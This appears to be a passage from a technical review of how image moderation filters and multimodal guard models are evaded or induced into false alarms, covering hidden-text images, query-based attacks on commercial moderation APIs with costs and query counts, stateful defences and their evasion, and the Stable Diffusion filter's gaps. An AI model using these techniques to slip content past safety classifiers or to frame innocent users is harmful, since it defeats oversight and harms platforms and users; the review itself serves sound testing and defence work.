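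The researchers then asked general-purpose models to transcribe any text in each image and label the image safe or unsafe. They recorded how often a model answered "safe" and how often its response contained the harmful message.

| Model | Hard to read: labelled safe | Hard to read: transcribed | Disguised: labelled safe | Disguised: transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 45.1% |
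| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 22.6% | 83.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.1% | 15.5% | 89.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 90.4% | 16.8% | 90.3% | 59.9% |

Li and colleagues call it "perceptual blindness" when a model fails to read the message, and "reasoning blockade" when it reads the message but fails to recognise it as harmful. The AI-generated scenes are the clearest case of perceptual blindness, since GPT-5 transcribed the message in only 0.3% of them. Model size made little difference within the Qwen family. A smaller test covered 27 models on about a tenth of the images, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled 82.4% of those images safe. Some techniques had only 7 to 13 images in that test, so its results for individual techniques are unreliable.

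The transcription figures are probably too high for English messages. The researchers count a message as transcribed if every character in it appears somewhere in the model's response, in any order, so a response containing the word "milk" counts as a transcription of "kill". The problem is worst for messages hidden in long harmless texts, because a transcript of the full text will contain most of the alphabet. It matters less for Chinese, which has thousands of characters.

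### Missing a message or approving it

GPT-5 flagged four of the 300 images with disguised messages, although it had transcribed the message in about 135 of them. It therefore approved at least 131 messages that, by the researchers' measure, it had read. The disguise may have caused these misses, but GPT-5 might also have approved many of the messages in plain type, for example if it didn't classify a shop's contact details as harmful. Li and colleagues report no test of the same messages without concealment, so their success rate doesn't show how often the disguise got a message approved that would otherwise have been flagged.

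Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, did run that comparison, and on commercial filters. Their peer-reviewed study appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision. They used an image generator to hide 62 slurs and hate symbols in 30 kinds of scene, such as forests and deserts. Of the 1,860 results, human annotators judged that 1,571 showed the message. In 1,031 of these they noticed it at once, and in the other 540 only after blurring or shrinking the picture. The table gives the share that each filter flagged:

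| Filter | Plain slurs (23) | Hidden slurs (604) | Plain symbols (39) | Hidden symbols (967) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Image Moderation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |

All four filters missed almost every hidden message, but they also missed most of the plain ones. Omni-moderation and SafeSearch do not check images for hate, so their failures show a missing rule rather than an inability to detect the messages. Only Microsoft's multimodal service flagged enough plain messages to show the effect of hiding them. It caught 17 of the 39 plain symbols but only about two of the 967 hidden ones.

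GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, judged every plain slur and symbol hateful but caught only 2.3% of the hidden slurs and 3.2% of the hidden symbols. It also identified only 7.4% of ordinary digits hidden in the same way. Digits aren't harmful, so misjudging harm can't explain that failure. After the researchers blurred the hateful pictures and increased their contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from about 3% to 70%.

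Newer models still have trouble reading such images. *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,076 of them, mostly profile photos, collected from a working moderation system. People already hide web addresses, contact details and slogans this way, though the collection doesn't show how common it is. Scored from 0 to 100 on how well their answers matched the correct transcription, people got 98.6, Claude Opus 5 got 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The test did not cover whether the models would judge the images safe.

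Fine texture seems to be a major cause of these misses. Peng and colleagues removed fine detail from pictures while keeping constant the number of pieces that an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, divided them into. The model's score rose from 29.2 to 67.0. Among commercial models, shrinking the pictures to 40 by 40 pixels raised Gemini's score to 44.9 but lowered Claude's to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's to 6.3. A vendor therefore can't assume that a cleaning step that helps one model will help another.

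### Better reading and more suspicion

In one of two defences they tried, Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL 235B to inspect each image step by step, looking for odd textures, transcribing all text and considering coded meanings. The share of harmful images labelled safe fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, while false alarms on ordinary web images rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. Detection did not improve at all on the AI-generated scenes, because the model hadn't read the messages in them and so couldn't reason about their meaning.

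The other defence was to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of SmuggleBench and an equal number of harmless images. On the other half, the share of harmful images labelled safe fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but successful transcriptions rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. The trained model blocked about three quarters of the low-contrast images while transcribing fewer than 5% of them. Li and colleagues infer that it had learned to recognise the style of the images rather than to read the text in them.

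Blocking by style may be acceptable if harmless images rarely look similar. But false alarms rose from 1.6% to 8.2% of harmless images, and this may understate the problem because those images were ordinary pictures from the web. A fairer test would use harmless messages in the same styles, such as handwritten birthday cards, small print and decorative posters.

Peng and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the hidden text. They gave a frozen copy of the model a shrunken version of each picture and the correct text, then trained the model to match the copy's predictions from the original picture alone. The trained model's score on the hidden-text images rose from 26.5 to 88.6, while its score on a standard document-reading test fell modestly, from 95.9 to 93.0. A filter would still need to determine whether the text it had read broke a rule.

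### Memes

Memes are harder to filter because they may contain no hidden text. For example, a photograph of rats and the caption "The new neighbours have moved in" are each harmless. Together they compare people to vermin if the meme is posted in a group that campaigns against immigrants, but they make a joke about the house if someone with a rat problem posts it.

A filter could miss the meme in three ways. It could fail to read the caption or recognise the rats, which would be a perception failure. It could recognise both but fail to connect them, or lack the information that racists have long compared people to vermin. It could also make the connection but classify the meme as allowed. The second and third are failures of judgement, unless the filter has no rule against hate or never received the context it needed.

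If a model can answer questions, a tester can investigate why it missed a harmful message by asking it to transcribe the caption, describe the picture, explain what the two imply together, and say whether that breaks a stated rule. The first wrong answer suggests where the process failed. The tester should ask for a verdict alone in a separate conversation, because the other questions may prompt the model to notice a connection it would otherwise have missed.

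Many filters return only scores, so the tester has to change the meme instead:

| Version | Expected verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The insult written out in plain words | Block | The filter lacks the rule or applies it badly |
| Rats with an unrelated caption | Allow | The picture alone triggers the filter |
| A removal van with the original caption | Allow | The caption alone triggers the filter |
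| Rats with the original caption, posted as an attack on immigrants | Block | If the other verdicts are right, the filter misses the connection or the context |

Facebook's Hateful Memes collection similarly pairs hateful memes with harmless ones that share a picture or a caption. One meme isn't enough for a diagnosis, because a score can change for incidental reasons, such as the brightness of the new picture. The tester would need many sets, and people would have to agree on the intended meaning of each.

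### When the filter and the main model receive different pictures

A filter can also miss a message because the copy it checked didn't contain it. The filter and the main model may need different image sizes or formats, so a product may convert an upload separately for each. If the conversions differ, the filter can approve one picture while the main model responds to another. The main model may then read and act on a message the filter missed, whereas with an ordinary gap between human and machine perception, it may miss the message too.

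If a filter works at 64 by 64 pixels and the main model at 512 by 512, each pixel in the filter's copy replaces an 8-by-8 block. Averaging the block keeps its overall brightness but loses fine lines, while keeping one pixel discards the other 63. The two resizing methods can therefore produce noticeably different pictures from the same file.

In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase a model reads in an image can depend on the image's size. They made 300 images in which sharp outlines spelled one phrase and soft shading spelled another, and tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At 512 by 512 pixels, people read both phrases in 96% of the images. The models read the outlined phrase in 80% to 99.7%, depending on the model and the instructions, but the shaded phrase in at most 1%. At 64 by 64 pixels, neither people nor models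 could read the outlined phrase, and the models read the shaded one in 94% to 100%. A filter that checked the small copy would have judged a different phrase from the one the main model read in the large copy. The researchers tested general models, not a product's filters, so their results illustrate how a filter could miss a message but don't show that any vendor's filter does.

Transparency can cause a similar mismatch. Formats such as PNG can store an opacity, α, for each pixel, from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for solid. To display the picture, software combines each stored colour value with a background:

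shown value = α × stored value + (1 − α) × background value

Black letters (pixel value 0) on a transparent canvas are easy to read against a white background (255) but disappear against a black one (0). If a filter's software fills transparent areas with black and the main model's software fills them with white, the filter checks a solid black image while the main model receives readable text. This can happen without an attacker, because many logos and stickers have transparent backgrounds.

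A vendor can avoid the transparency fault by converting each upload once into an opaque image and sending that copy to every component. Resizing is harder to standardise because the filter and the main model may accept different sizes, but the vendor can also run the filter on the version resized for the main model. It can check for mismatches by saving and comparing the images each component receives. An outsider can ask the main model to describe an image, but a filter that only blocks or allows uploads doesn't show which version it checked.

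## Probing a filter by repeated queries

In a query-based attack, someone submits a picture to a filter, uses the answer to decide what to change, and repeats this until the filter lets the picture through. An outsider can do this even if the filter answers only "blocked" or "allowed". An attack prepared on stand-in models needs no queries to the target, and Alecci and colleagues chose their edits in advance. A query-based attacker adapts to each answer, so how much the answer reveals matters a great deal.

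### What each kind of answer gives away

Suppose a filter gives a violating picture a score of 0.88 and blocks everything at 0.5 or above. A tester makes two small changes, one at a time. The first brings the score to 0.86 and the second to 0.89. If the filter returns scores, the tester can keep the first change and reverse the second. For a picture *x*, a direction of change **u** and a small step *h*, the slope of the score is roughly

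(*s*(*x* + *h***u**) − *s*(*x*)) / *h*

and a negative slope means that the change helps. By measuring many directions, an attacker can estimate what a white-box tester would calculate from the weights.

If a filter answers only yes or no and blocks a picture and two altered versions of it, the tester can't tell whether either change moved the picture closer to being allowed. The tester can still find the boundary between blocked and allowed by blending a blocked picture with an allowed one, checking whether the blend is blocked, and repeatedly halving the gap. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

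Only close to the boundary, where tiny changes flip the verdict, do such answers also hint at a direction. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the usual estimate as

**g** = (1/*n*) Σᵢ φ(*x* + δ**u**ᵢ) **u**ᵢ

Here the **u**ᵢ are *n* random directions, δ is a small step, and φ is +1 if the filter allows the changed picture and −1 if it blocks it. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so a good estimate can take many queries.

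From a category label, a tester can learn which rule a picture broke and sometimes whether an edit partly worked. In 2019 Baidu and Alibaba sorted pictures into "porn", "sexy" and "normal", so a tester could see partial progress when an edit moved a picture from "porn" to "sexy", which would not have been visible if the result had been only "blocked".

Testers learn the least from the vague refusals of consumer apps. A refusal may come from the upload filter, the main model or the output filter, and the main model may respond differently to the same request on another day. If a product refuses an unchanged picture 80% of the time, independently on each try, the picture has a 67% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. A tester who edited the picture before each try could easily conclude that an edit had worked. The only way to avoid this mistake is to repeat every query, including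 the one with the original picture.

### The 2019 study of cloud detectors

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* still appears to be the broadest query-based test of commercial moderation services. It covers pornography detectors from Amazon, Microsoft (Azure), Google, Baidu and Alibaba, violence detectors from Google, Baidu and Alibaba, and detectors of politicians from Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. The researchers collected 100 pictures of each kind, shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels, and for each service kept only the pictures it flagged. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the verdict completely, so a drop from "very likely" to "likely" was a failure.

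They tried four families of attack:

- Ordinary edits added noise, changed the brightness, or reduced the picture to greyscale or to pure black and white.
- The "single-pixel" attack, named after earlier work, in fact changed up to 2,000 pixels, scattered over the person or face in the picture.
- Local search tried changes to different pixels and kept those that lowered the service's score most.
- Boundary search started with the person painted over, which the service allowed, and restored as much of the original as it could without triggering the filter. The researchers counted only results that restored over 80% of the pixels.

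The table gives success rates for the last three, with the median number of queries in brackets for the two searches.

| Detector | Pictures | Scattered pixels | Local search | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography, Azure | 54 | 91% | 54% (50) | 80% (990) |
| Pornography, Google | 90 | 59% | not run | 78% (660) |
| Pornography, Amazon | 84 | 50% | not run | not run |
| Pornography, Baidu | 95 | 13% | 34% (350) | 46% (1,710) |
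| Pornography, Alibaba | 67 | 12% | 19% (618) | 36% (240) |
| Violence, Baidu | 32 | 88% | 100% (150) | 91% (780) |
| Violence, Alibaba | 67 | 49% | 72% (251) | 67% (780) |
| Violence, Google | 30 | 8% | not run | 75% (540) |
| Politicians, Baidu | 45 | 96% | 60% (250) | 82% (690) |
| Politicians, Alibaba | 49 | 86% | 46% (101) | 67% (360) |
| Politicians, Amazon | 57 | 84% | not run | not run |

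The paper also reports success rates of about 100% for ordinary edits, but that figure means little because the researchers kept increasing the noise and brightness until each picture passed the filter.

The query counts cover only the attacks that worked. Boundary search on Alibaba's pornography detector took a median of 240 queries, but it failed on 64% of the pictures, and the paper doesn't give how many queries those failures used. Still, no successful search took more than 2,820 queries, and the researchers stayed within the vendors' free allowances. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, the median successful boundary search on its pornography detector would have cost about a dollar.

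Violent pictures were much easier than pornographic ones to get past Baidu's and Alibaba's detectors. At Google, the difference depended on the attack. Scattered pixels got 59% of pornographic pictures past its detector but only 8% of violent ones (the paper's text reports no successes for violent pictures), while boundary search worked about equally well on both. Converting pictures to greyscale, which has no adjustable strength, worked better on violent pictures than on pornographic ones at all three companies (84% against 0% at Baidu, 31% against 4% at Google and 19% against 0% at Alibaba). This might be partly because blood loses its red.

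The researchers speculate that Google concentrated on violence and terrorism, while Baidu and Alibaba concentrated on pornography because of Chinese censorship. But Google flagged 90 of the 100 unedited pornographic pictures and only 30 of the unedited violent ones, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The researchers also suggest that violent scenes are more varied and complex, which fits the unedited results better. Neither explanation has much support, because there were only about 30 violent pictures for two of the three companies.

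The vendors acknowledged the researchers' reports, but the paper doesn't report what they fixed, and the models have changed since. Query-based attacks now need far fewer queries. The first attack to use only yes-or-no answers needed more than 100,000 per picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that they needed only about 10 to 20 on image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga, using only the top label.

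The 2019 result against a labelling service doesn't transfer directly to moderation. A labelling service chooses among thousands of labels, and any wrong label counted as a success, so getting a spaniel labelled as a retriever would have been enough. An attack on a nudity filter has to change the classification from unsafe to safe. No one appears to have repeated the 2019 searches on the current services of Amazon, Google or OpenAI.

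### Why a blocked query costs more

Researchers usually compare these attacks by the total number of queries. On a social network, however, a blocked upload can get an account throttled or suspended, while an allowed one attracts no attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count the two separately:

cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

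*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* assigns every query a base cost *c*₀ and adds *c*_flagged for each blocked query. In its tests of six earlier attacks on a public image classifier, at least half of each attack's queries fell on the blocked side. This is because the attacks locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between an allowed image and a blocked one, and the midpoint is blocked about half the time. The paper's alternative approaches the boundary from the allowed side in smaller steps, which results in slightly fewer blocked queries but many more allowed ones. The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

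They tried both kinds of search against an unnamed commercial nudity detector, using 200 pictures and allowing visible changes of up to 32/255. The first two rows below show their results, and the others apply invented costs with *c*₀ = 1.

| | Ordinary search | Cautious search |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 225 | 311 |
| Blocked queries | 172 | 79 |
| Cost if a block adds nothing | 225 | 311 |
| Cost if a block adds 100 | 17,425 | 8,211 |

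The cautious search uses 38% more queries in total, but it is the better choice if each block carries a penalty equivalent to more than 86/93 (about 0.92) of a query. If a study reported only total queries, its ranking of the two searches would therefore be wrong for almost any platform that punishes violations.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated how many accounts an attacker would need under Meta's published policy of restricting an account for a day after seven violations. Dividing the blocked queries by seven gives about 25 accounts for the ordinary search and 12 for the cautious one, assuming that the attacker abandons an account at the first restriction instead of waiting a day. These figures were calculated rather than tested, since the detector in the study is designed to receive explicit pictures from customers and its operator charges the same for every query.

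Allowed queries can also use up an attacker's accounts. Salmani and colleagues note that some cautious searches make about a million allowed queries for every 100 blocked ones. X permits 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after ten violations. If the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches either limit, the 100 blocked queries use up 10 accounts and the million allowed ones about 400. Their own method adapts the search to how heavily a blocked query counts relative to an allowed one, and in some settings it cuts the weighted total by up to 40%.

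*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred blocked queries are enough to alert a defender. This seems right for the 172, and probably for the 79, on a platform that monitors violations. The objection is weaker when a vendor sells the filter as a service, because customers who moderate other people's uploads routinely send it violating images.

### Hiding the scores

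A vendor can respond to probing by making its filter's answers less informative. According to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, attacks that rely on scores are easy to stop by rounding the scores or adding noise to them. The 2019 study offers some support, since its researchers couldn't run local search on Google's detectors, which returned words such as "likely" instead of numbers.

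Boundary search got 78% of the pornographic pictures and 75% of the violent ones past Google's filter, with fewer queries than it needed against Baidu's. Liu and colleagues' results on labelling services also suggest that hiding scores now protects a filter much less than it did when label-only attacks took 100,000 queries. Hiding scores slows attackers down but does not stop them from finding the boundary.

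Withholding scores hurts honest users more than attackers. Without them, a customer can't choose a threshold that suits its own site or send borderline pictures to human reviewers. A tester can't tell whether a picture that passed after an edit originally scored 0.99 or 0.51, although the first would be a much more serious failure. Perhaps for these reasons, Amazon and OpenAI still return scores.

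### Limiting the number of queries

A rate limit is simple and would have stopped the early attacks, but it does little against the later ones. More than half of the successful searches in the 2019 study took 1,000 queries or fewer. Websites that moderate uploads routinely send that many in a short time, so a limit low enough to stop the searches would also block paying customers.

A daily query limit hinders testers more than attackers, because an attacker may need to get only one picture past the filter, while a tester needs thousands of pictures and several versions of each. At 1,000 queries a day, the median boundary search on Google's pornography detector would finish within a day, but Alecci and colleagues' 600,000 queries would take 600 days. A vendor could raise the limit for approved testers, but it would then decide who evaluates its filter.

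### Detecting series of similar queries

Query-based attacks submit many near-copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the sequence of queries rather than a single altered picture. The defence stores a compact summary of each query and compares new queries with the stored ones. If a new query is too similar, the service rejects it or bans the account.

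The original version stored each account's queries separately, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a single store for all users, along with query summaries that are quick to compare. It reported detecting attacks that needed thousands of queries, often within the first few.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed that Blacklight completely stopped existing attacks, then designed new ones that took the defence into account. These raised success rates against four stateful defences from close to 0% to almost 100%. The weakness is partly inherent, because an attacker learns something from every rejection about which queries the defence treats as similar. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks either.

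A vendor could respond by treating less similar pictures as suspicious too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the resulting increase in false alarms. Stills from a security camera, for instance, are nearly identical but not part of an attack.

Lee and colleagues try to tell attacks from harmless sequences with a second check. They expect the scores to be correlated over time in an attack, because each picture depends on the answers to earlier ones, but not in harmless frames. In their experiments, the method detected all the attacks, with false alarms on at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier method. Their method also withstood the attack designed by Feng and colleagues.

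A 6% false-positive rate is still a problem if attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 sequences of similar queries is an attack, the method will catch it and wrongly flag about 60 others. A vendor could reasonably use a flag to prompt a closer look, but not to ban accounts automatically. These were also laboratory experiments on research classifiers, and an attack designed against the new method may do better, as attacks designed against Blacklight did.

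This defence is the most awkward of the three for testers. Measuring how much noise a filter tolerates means sending the same picture at many noise levels, which a system that checks only similarity cannot distinguish from an attack. Lee and colleagues' second check might not flag a tester who fixed all the edits in advance, but it could, because scores that fall steadily as the noise increases are also correlated over time. If the service rejects such queries without explanation, the tester may record the rejections as correct detections of the content and overestimate how well the filter works.

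### Looking for a missing rule

In all the attacks so far, the attacker looks for gaps, meaning inputs that a filter passes despite having a rule against them. A tester can also check whether the filter has a rule against some kind of content at all. This requires no search, only clear, unedited examples of each kind. Suppose 30 unmistakable pictures of violence all pass. A filter that caught just 10% of such pictures would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the tested filter very probably has no working rule against violence.

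Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found a missing rule of this kind. Stable Diffusion is an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, and anyone could download it together with its filter. The filter uses CLIP to turn each generated picture into a vector **v** and compares it with 17 stored vectors **c**₁ to **c**₁₇, each representing a forbidden concept. It blacks out the picture if, for any concept *i*,

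cos(**v**, **c**ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and *t*ᵢ is that concept's threshold. The developers published the code, the vectors and the thresholds, but no documentation and no list of the words behind the vectors.

The researchers compared the stored vectors with those of candidate words, recovering 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and finding near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sexual content rather than violence or gore, and violent pictures that the researchers generated passed the filter. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, made the filter stricter by lowering the 17 thresholds. Because those thresholds applied only to sexual content, lowering them did nothing to block violent pictures of children.

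Developers who built on Stable Diffusion could not learn from any documentation that they needed another filter for violence. Outsiders also had little time to discover the omission. Stability AI gave researchers access 12 days before the public release, but the filter arrived only three days before it.

Knowing the list of sexual terms doesn't reveal every fault in the filter. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz, a difference no one would expect from the list. Documentation can show which rules are missing, but researchers still need tests to find out how well the existing rules work.

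### Should a filter's rules be secret?

Supporters of secrecy argue that people who know exactly what a filter looks for can produce material just outside its rules. If they have to guess, they waste effort and risk penalties. Supporters assume that outsiders can't easily discover the rules, that knowing the rules would help them, and that secrecy harms everyone else less than it harms attackers.

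None of these assumptions held for Stable Diffusion. Outsiders recovered the list in weeks, and the researchers later learned that the words were already in plain text in one of LAION's repositories. The list was also of little use to an attacker. Anyone who wanted violent pictures could learn that the filter had no rule against them by requesting one, and the researchers got sexual content past the filter with a method that didn't require knowing the listed concepts. Developers needed the list most, to decide whether the filter was adequate for uses such as a children's app.

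The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit language, and did not cite protection from attackers. They could have warned other developers without using explicit language by stating that the filter covered sexual content but not violence.

The case is weaker evidence about filters that run on a vendor's own servers. An outsider has no stored vectors to compare with candidate words and may be suspended for sending violating pictures. A few clear examples would still easily reveal broad omissions, but working out exact thresholds and the treatment of borderline material would take much longer. Keeping such details secret may therefore slow attackers down, though hiding whole categories hardly does.

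Rando and colleagues go further and recommend that safety measures be fully open. They cite the cryptographic principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its components secret. A cipher can follow this principle because it also has a secret key, which its owner can replace if someone discovers it. An ordinary image filter has no such key, and publishing its weights permits white-box attacks like Meta's on Llama Guard 3 Vision.

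Lee and colleagues' detector of query series comes closer to the cryptographic model, because they publish the method but keep secret the random values that determine how it compares pictures. Developers of content filters could publish the categories, known failures and version history while keeping the weights private. OpenAI already publishes omni-moderation's categories, but Stable Diffusion's developers published no such list in 2022.

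## Harmless images that filters are made to block

A filter raises a false alarm when it blocks something harmless. Most false alarms happen without an attacker, because the filter misjudges ordinary material. Researchers call this over-blocking or over-moderation. An attacker can also cause a false alarm by altering a harmless picture until the filter classifies it as a violation.

The two need separate measurements. For over-blocking, a tester submits unaltered harmless items and counts how many the filter blocks. For induced false alarms, the tester keeps only the harmless pictures that the filter passed, alters them and counts again. With *f*(*x*) for the filter's verdict on picture *x* and δ for the alteration,

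induced false-alarm rate = number of *x* with *f*(*x*) = safe and *f*(*x* + δ) = unsafe / number of *x* with *f*(*x*) = safe

The induced rate is the bypass rate with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped, so it measures how often an attack makes a filter block a safe image. It can be high even for a filter that almost never blocks an ordinary holiday photograph.

### Who is harmed

An attacker who wants to get a violating picture past a filter usually uploads it themselves, but a harmless picture made to trigger the filter is uploaded by an innocent user who found it online. The product rejects the request and may cite a rule about violent crime, even though the photograph shows a parked van. The user can't see what triggered the block, and if the service counts violations, it may penalize the user's account.

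False warnings may also harm the service. Shi and colleagues predict that, as with the boy who cried wolf, people who keep getting false warnings will stop trusting them, and that some may switch the filter off, which would remove the protection against real violations. The researchers tested only whether guard models gave the wrong verdict, not how users reacted.

Induced false alarms have been described as unexplored, which is true only of images aimed at guard models. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, had already induced them with text. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests, but the attacker had to insert the string into the user's requests, for example by tampering with the user's software. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, altered harmless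 images so that the main model itself refused to answer. With changes of at most 8/255, the open model LLaVA-1.5 refused more than 88% of harmless questions about altered images from one dataset.

### Four guard models and unforeseen requests

Shi and colleagues presented their attack at the KDD conference in August 2026. They tested it on four open guard models: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They took 100 harmless pictures of streets, rooms and everyday objects from each of two public collections, TextVQA and VQAv2, which test whether models can answer questions about images.

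An attacker who publishes a picture doesn't know what users will ask an AI to do with it. One user may want the background removed, and another may want a story about the van. A guard model classifies the picture and the request together, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write ten realistic requests for each picture, none of which they had used to prepare the attack. They replaced any request that made the guard block the unaltered picture.

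Shao and colleagues' method, adapted to guard models, collects some likely requests and alters the image until the guard model answers "unsafe" to all of them. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, it succeeded 96.5% of the time with the requests used to prepare the image, but only 68.7% of the time with realistic requests.

An attacker can instead ignore the requests and move the harmless picture's vector towards that of one violent photograph, since guard models tend to block a picture that looks clearly unsafe whatever text accompanies it. But the photograph's vector also represents its colours, setting and composition. The search may use much of its small budget to match a dark street or a red jacket, which has little to do with why the guard would block the photograph.

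Shi and colleagues use many unsafe pictures. If **v** is the altered picture's vector and **u**₁ to **u**_N are the vectors of *N* unsafe pictures, the main part of their objective is to minimise

*L* = −log( (1/*N*) Σⱼ exp( cos(**v**, **u**ⱼ) / τ ) )

*L* falls as the cosines rise, which happens when the altered picture comes to resemble the unsafe ones in the guard's internal representation. The constant τ controls how much the closest unsafe pictures dominate. For example, if two unsafe pictures have cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, the closer one gets 60% of the weight when τ is 1 and 98% when τ is 0.1. A second term in the objective checks that the guard outputs "unsafe" for some sample requests.

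The table gives success rates on realistic requests for the TextVQA pictures at 16/255. "One target" is the better of two existing methods that match a single target.

| Guard model | Sample requests only | One target | Many unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 68.7% | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 62.3% | 57.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 64.8% | 60.5% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 62.3% | 58.4% | 75.6% |

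Results on VQAv2 were similar, at 77.2% to 84.3%. Llama Guard 3 Vision also blocked 75% of the altered TextVQA pictures and 78% of the altered VQAv2 pictures without any text, so the effect comes largely from the pictures.

The paper defines success as a share of pictures, but 100 pictures can't produce a figure of 82.8%. The figure is presumably a share of the 1,000 combinations of picture and request. If about 83 pictures fail with every request, rewording the request won't help with those pictures. If every picture fails with about eight requests in ten, a user who rewords the request will often succeed. The paper doesn't report which is closer to the truth.

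### Why more unsafe pictures help

The new method succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe picture to match, 82% with 50 and 85% with 100. Shi and colleagues conclude that a large set lets the attack learn what unsafe pictures have in common. The guard is more likely to use features shared by a stabbing, a shooting and a beating, while details of a single picture, such as the colour of a victim's jacket, average out across the set.

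A larger set also gives the search more possible targets. The formula favours the unsafe pictures that are already closest, and the vector of a harmless kitchen photograph may need to move only a little to resemble that of a kitchen with a knife in it. The researchers' plot of the vectors shows the altered pictures spread across the unsafe region instead of gathered at one point, which fits this explanation as well as it fits theirs. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by running the search with 100 unsafe pictures but matching each harmless picture only to its nearest one.

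The 38% is also oddly low compared with other methods' results on the same guard model. The older methods that match one target reached about 60%, and the method that uses no unsafe pictures reached 68.7%. Part of the rise from 38% to 85% may therefore reflect how badly this method works with a single picture. Comparing it with the older methods is safer and gives a gain of about 13 to 25 percentage points.

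### Choosing the accusation

An attacker can also influence which rule the guard reports a picture as breaking. Shi and colleagues used unsafe pictures from a single category and counted an attack as successful only if the guard reported that category.

| Guard model | Chosen category | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Violent crimes | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Sex-related crimes | 79.8% |
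| LLaVA-Guard | Violence, harm or cruelty | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Sexual content | 77.3% |

These rates are almost as high as those for any "unsafe" verdict. This makes the attack more serious for the person who uploads the picture, because a service may suspend an account over a suspected sex crime but would only reject a picture with mild nudity. The attack also makes moderation logs less reliable as evidence, so if a guard model's label is the only evidence against a user, someone should look at the picture before the service acts.

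### Compression and smoothing

Many services compress or resize pictures before checking them, and so do the social networks where an attacker might post them. The researchers tried three simple treatments on pictures altered by at most 8/255 and aimed at Llama Guard 3 Vision:

| Treatment | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.0% |
| Average smoothing | 61.4% |

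Even the best treatment stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The attack wasn't designed to survive these treatments, so an attacker who planned for them might do better. On the other hand, the researchers did not test resizing or cropping, and a picture may go through both when someone downloads it from a social network, trims it and uploads it elsewhere.

Stronger cleaning makes the main model less accurate. When Shao and colleagues tested defences against their attack on main models, cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model reduced refusals but lowered the main model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. Adding random noise lowered it to about 80%. A model trained on altered pictures still refused about 60% of them and answered ordinary questions less accurately.

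### How far the threat extends

Shi and colleagues' attack requires the guard model's weights. An attacker could therefore use it against a product that runs Llama Guard 3 Vision as Meta published it, if they know or guess which guard the product uses. The researchers did not test a commercial filter, but they name OpenAI's omni-moderation as an example of the kind of component at risk.

Their transfer results give little reason to think the attack would fool a closed filter. Pictures prepared on one guard model caused false alarms on the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Pictures that worked on Llama Guard 3 Vision 82.8% of the time worked on LLaVA-Guard only 0.9% of the time. The researchers attribute the low transfer to the guards' different image encoders. They present it as an advantage for a company attacking a competitor, because the altered pictures would not disrupt the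 attacker's own service. But an attacker who guesses the wrong guard would cause few false alarms.

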